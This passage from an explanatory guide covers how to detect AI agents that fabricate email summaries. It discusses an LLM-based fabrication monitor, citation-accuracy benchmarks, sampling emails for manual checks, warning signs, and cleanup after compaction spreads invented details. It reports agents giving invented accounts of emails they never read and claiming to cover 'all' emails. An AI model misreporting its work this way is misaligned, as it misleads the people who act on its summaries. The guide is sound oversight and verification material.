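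A language model asked to check a summary for fabrications without using code can reject correct work. An early version of the monitor worked this way, and of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to the model having no way to verify the answers it judged. Their finished monitor is better but still makes mistakes. Its recalculation step sometimes misread the task and rejected correct answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers with the monitor than without it. The full version also called its model 6.4 times per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps, which makes it expensive to use with an agent that handles every incoming email.

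### Checking the citations

Many agents cite a source for each claim, such as an email or a page of an attachment. This makes a summary much faster to check, but the citations can be wrong.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. A model scored on "strict attributed accuracy" only if both the answer and the evidence were good enough.

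| Model | Answer score | Strict attributed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models answered about equally well, but their scores with citations ranged from 76.0 to 17.5, so answer quality was a poor guide to citation quality. The two columns can't simply be subtracted, because the first is an average that gives credit for partly correct answers and the second counts only complete successes.

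Badly drawn boxes around the right evidence explain little of the gap. Ma and colleagues found that they caused between 1% and 5% of failures, depending on the model. Between 34.8% and 51.7% came from citing the wrong page or the wrong element on a page. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong* reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases, compared with just under 58% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

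Part of the problem seems to be that *CiteVQA* requires models to cite evidence by giving the coordinates of a box on the page, which may be an unfamiliar way for them to refer to text. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, repeated the test on 719 of the questions with six open models. They asked for word-for-word quotations instead, and a separate program located each quotation in the document. Between 82% and 97% of the correct answers lacked proper evidence when models gave coordinates, compared with 39% to 65% when they gave quotations. The answers were about as good as before.

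An agent should cite an email by its number and quote the sentence it relied on. Code can then confirm that the sentence is in that email, and a person can judge whether it supports the claim. A quotation is more useful than a page number, because models can give unreliable page numbers. Liu and colleagues had their program ignore the models' page numbers for this reason.

Even with quotations, at least 39% of the correct answers in that test lacked proper evidence, although some of those failures may have come from the program that located the quotations. A wrong citation doesn't prove that the model didn't read the right passage, because in both studies the models received the documents and still pointed to the wrong place. To find out whether the text was delivered, a reviewer has to check the log.

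### Checking a sample by hand

A buyer often can't see the log, and even an operator who can will want to read some of the emails, because code can't check whether a summary line gives the right impression of an email. Few people will read all 400. The number they need to read depends on how many the model missed.

Suppose the model didn't receive 105 of the 400 emails, and someone picks ten at random and compares them with the summary. The chance that all ten are among the 295 that the model did receive is

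(295/400) × (294/399) × … × (286/391),

which is 4.6%. Ten checks therefore include at least one unread email about 95% of the time. Smaller gaps are much harder to find:

| Unread emails out of 400 | Random checks for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 105 | 10 |
| 40 | 28 |
| 20 | 55 |
| 4 | About 210 |
| 1 | 380 |

If the model left four emails unread, ten checks would include one of them less than 10% of the time. Ten clean checks are good evidence against a loss as large as 105 emails, but the model could still have missed dozens.

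These figures assume that the checker can always recognise an unread email, but a summary guessed from the subject line alone may match the email well enough to pass. If half of the guesses pass, ten checks have only about a 75% chance of exposing a gap of 105 emails, and a 95% chance requires about 21 checks. The checker should look for a detail that could only come from the body of the email, such as an amount or a proposed date. If the summary lines are too short to contain such details, the checker can first ask for a more detailed summary, though the agent might then read emails that it skipped before.

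Software usually cuts text in a predictable place, so it makes sense to check the emails most at risk first. If the harness drops the oldest messages, checking the oldest email reveals the loss, whether four are missing or 105. A sensible order is the oldest email, the newest, the longest and one with an attachment, followed by a random sample. Code or a random-number table should choose that sample, because people tend to pick emails they remember, which are often the easiest to guess the contents of.

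### Signs a reader can look for

Someone who receives only the summary can't do any of these checks, but some features of the text are worth a second look:

- a line that adds nothing to the subject of the email
- a run of lines without dates, amounts or names, especially at the start or end of the period
- a quotation that a search of the mailbox doesn't find
- a detail that belongs to something else, like the project name in the madewithlove case
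- a claim about "all" the emails with no count of how many the agent read

The missing quotation is the best of these, but checking for it requires access to the mailbox. The others are weak because many real emails contain nothing worth reporting beyond the subject, so a correct summary of one will look empty.

A vague line can be weak evidence that the model didn't read an email, especially when few emails went unread. Suppose 90% of the lines about unread emails are vague, and so are 30% of the lines about emails the model did read. With 105 unread emails, the summary has about 183 vague lines, and roughly half of them concern unread emails. With four unread emails, it has about 122 vague lines, and only three or four of them concern unread emails, so a reader who followed up every vague line would waste their time on 97% of them.

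A summary without these signs may still be fabricated. The fake email in the madewithlove case was specific and looked legitimate enough that the developer started a security investigation. A reader who has any doubt about an important line should open the original email.

### After finding a fabricated summary

The operator should first save the summary, the complete request that produced it, the tool results and any files the harness stored. The session may be compacted or deleted later, and without the request nobody can tell whether the agent misread an email or never read it. If the agent can also take actions, the operator should pause it and check the log for anything it did based on the false content, such as archiving a message or sending a reply.

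The people who received the summary need a correction that identifies the false lines and lists the emails the agent didn't read. A general warning that the summary may contain errors isn't enough for someone who has already booked a warehouse for the wrong date.

The false content may also have spread. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a case in Claude Code and warns that later sessions treat a statement in a compaction summary as established fact, because the model cannot tell a confirmed result from one merely stated in the summary. The operator should search the agent's notes, saved memory and later reports for the invented date or name, and correct every copy. The replacement summary should come from a new session that starts from the original emails, because the old session's context window still contains the invented text.

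The next task is to compare lengths, as described earlier, to find the step that lost the text, and then to look for other summaries with the same fault. If the cause was a 2 KB preview, every logged run in which the model never opened the saved file is suspect, even if nobody has complained about it.

For the fix, the madewithlove developer recommends having code check the form of the data before the model acts on it, instead of adding stronger warnings to the prompt. Code could have noticed that a 52 KB email had arrived as a preview with an empty body, and fetched the `parts` field before the model tried to decode anything. The operator can then replay the saved request with the fix in place, and should also add it to the regular test set, with the names and dates changed, so that a later update can't reintroduce the fault unnoticed.
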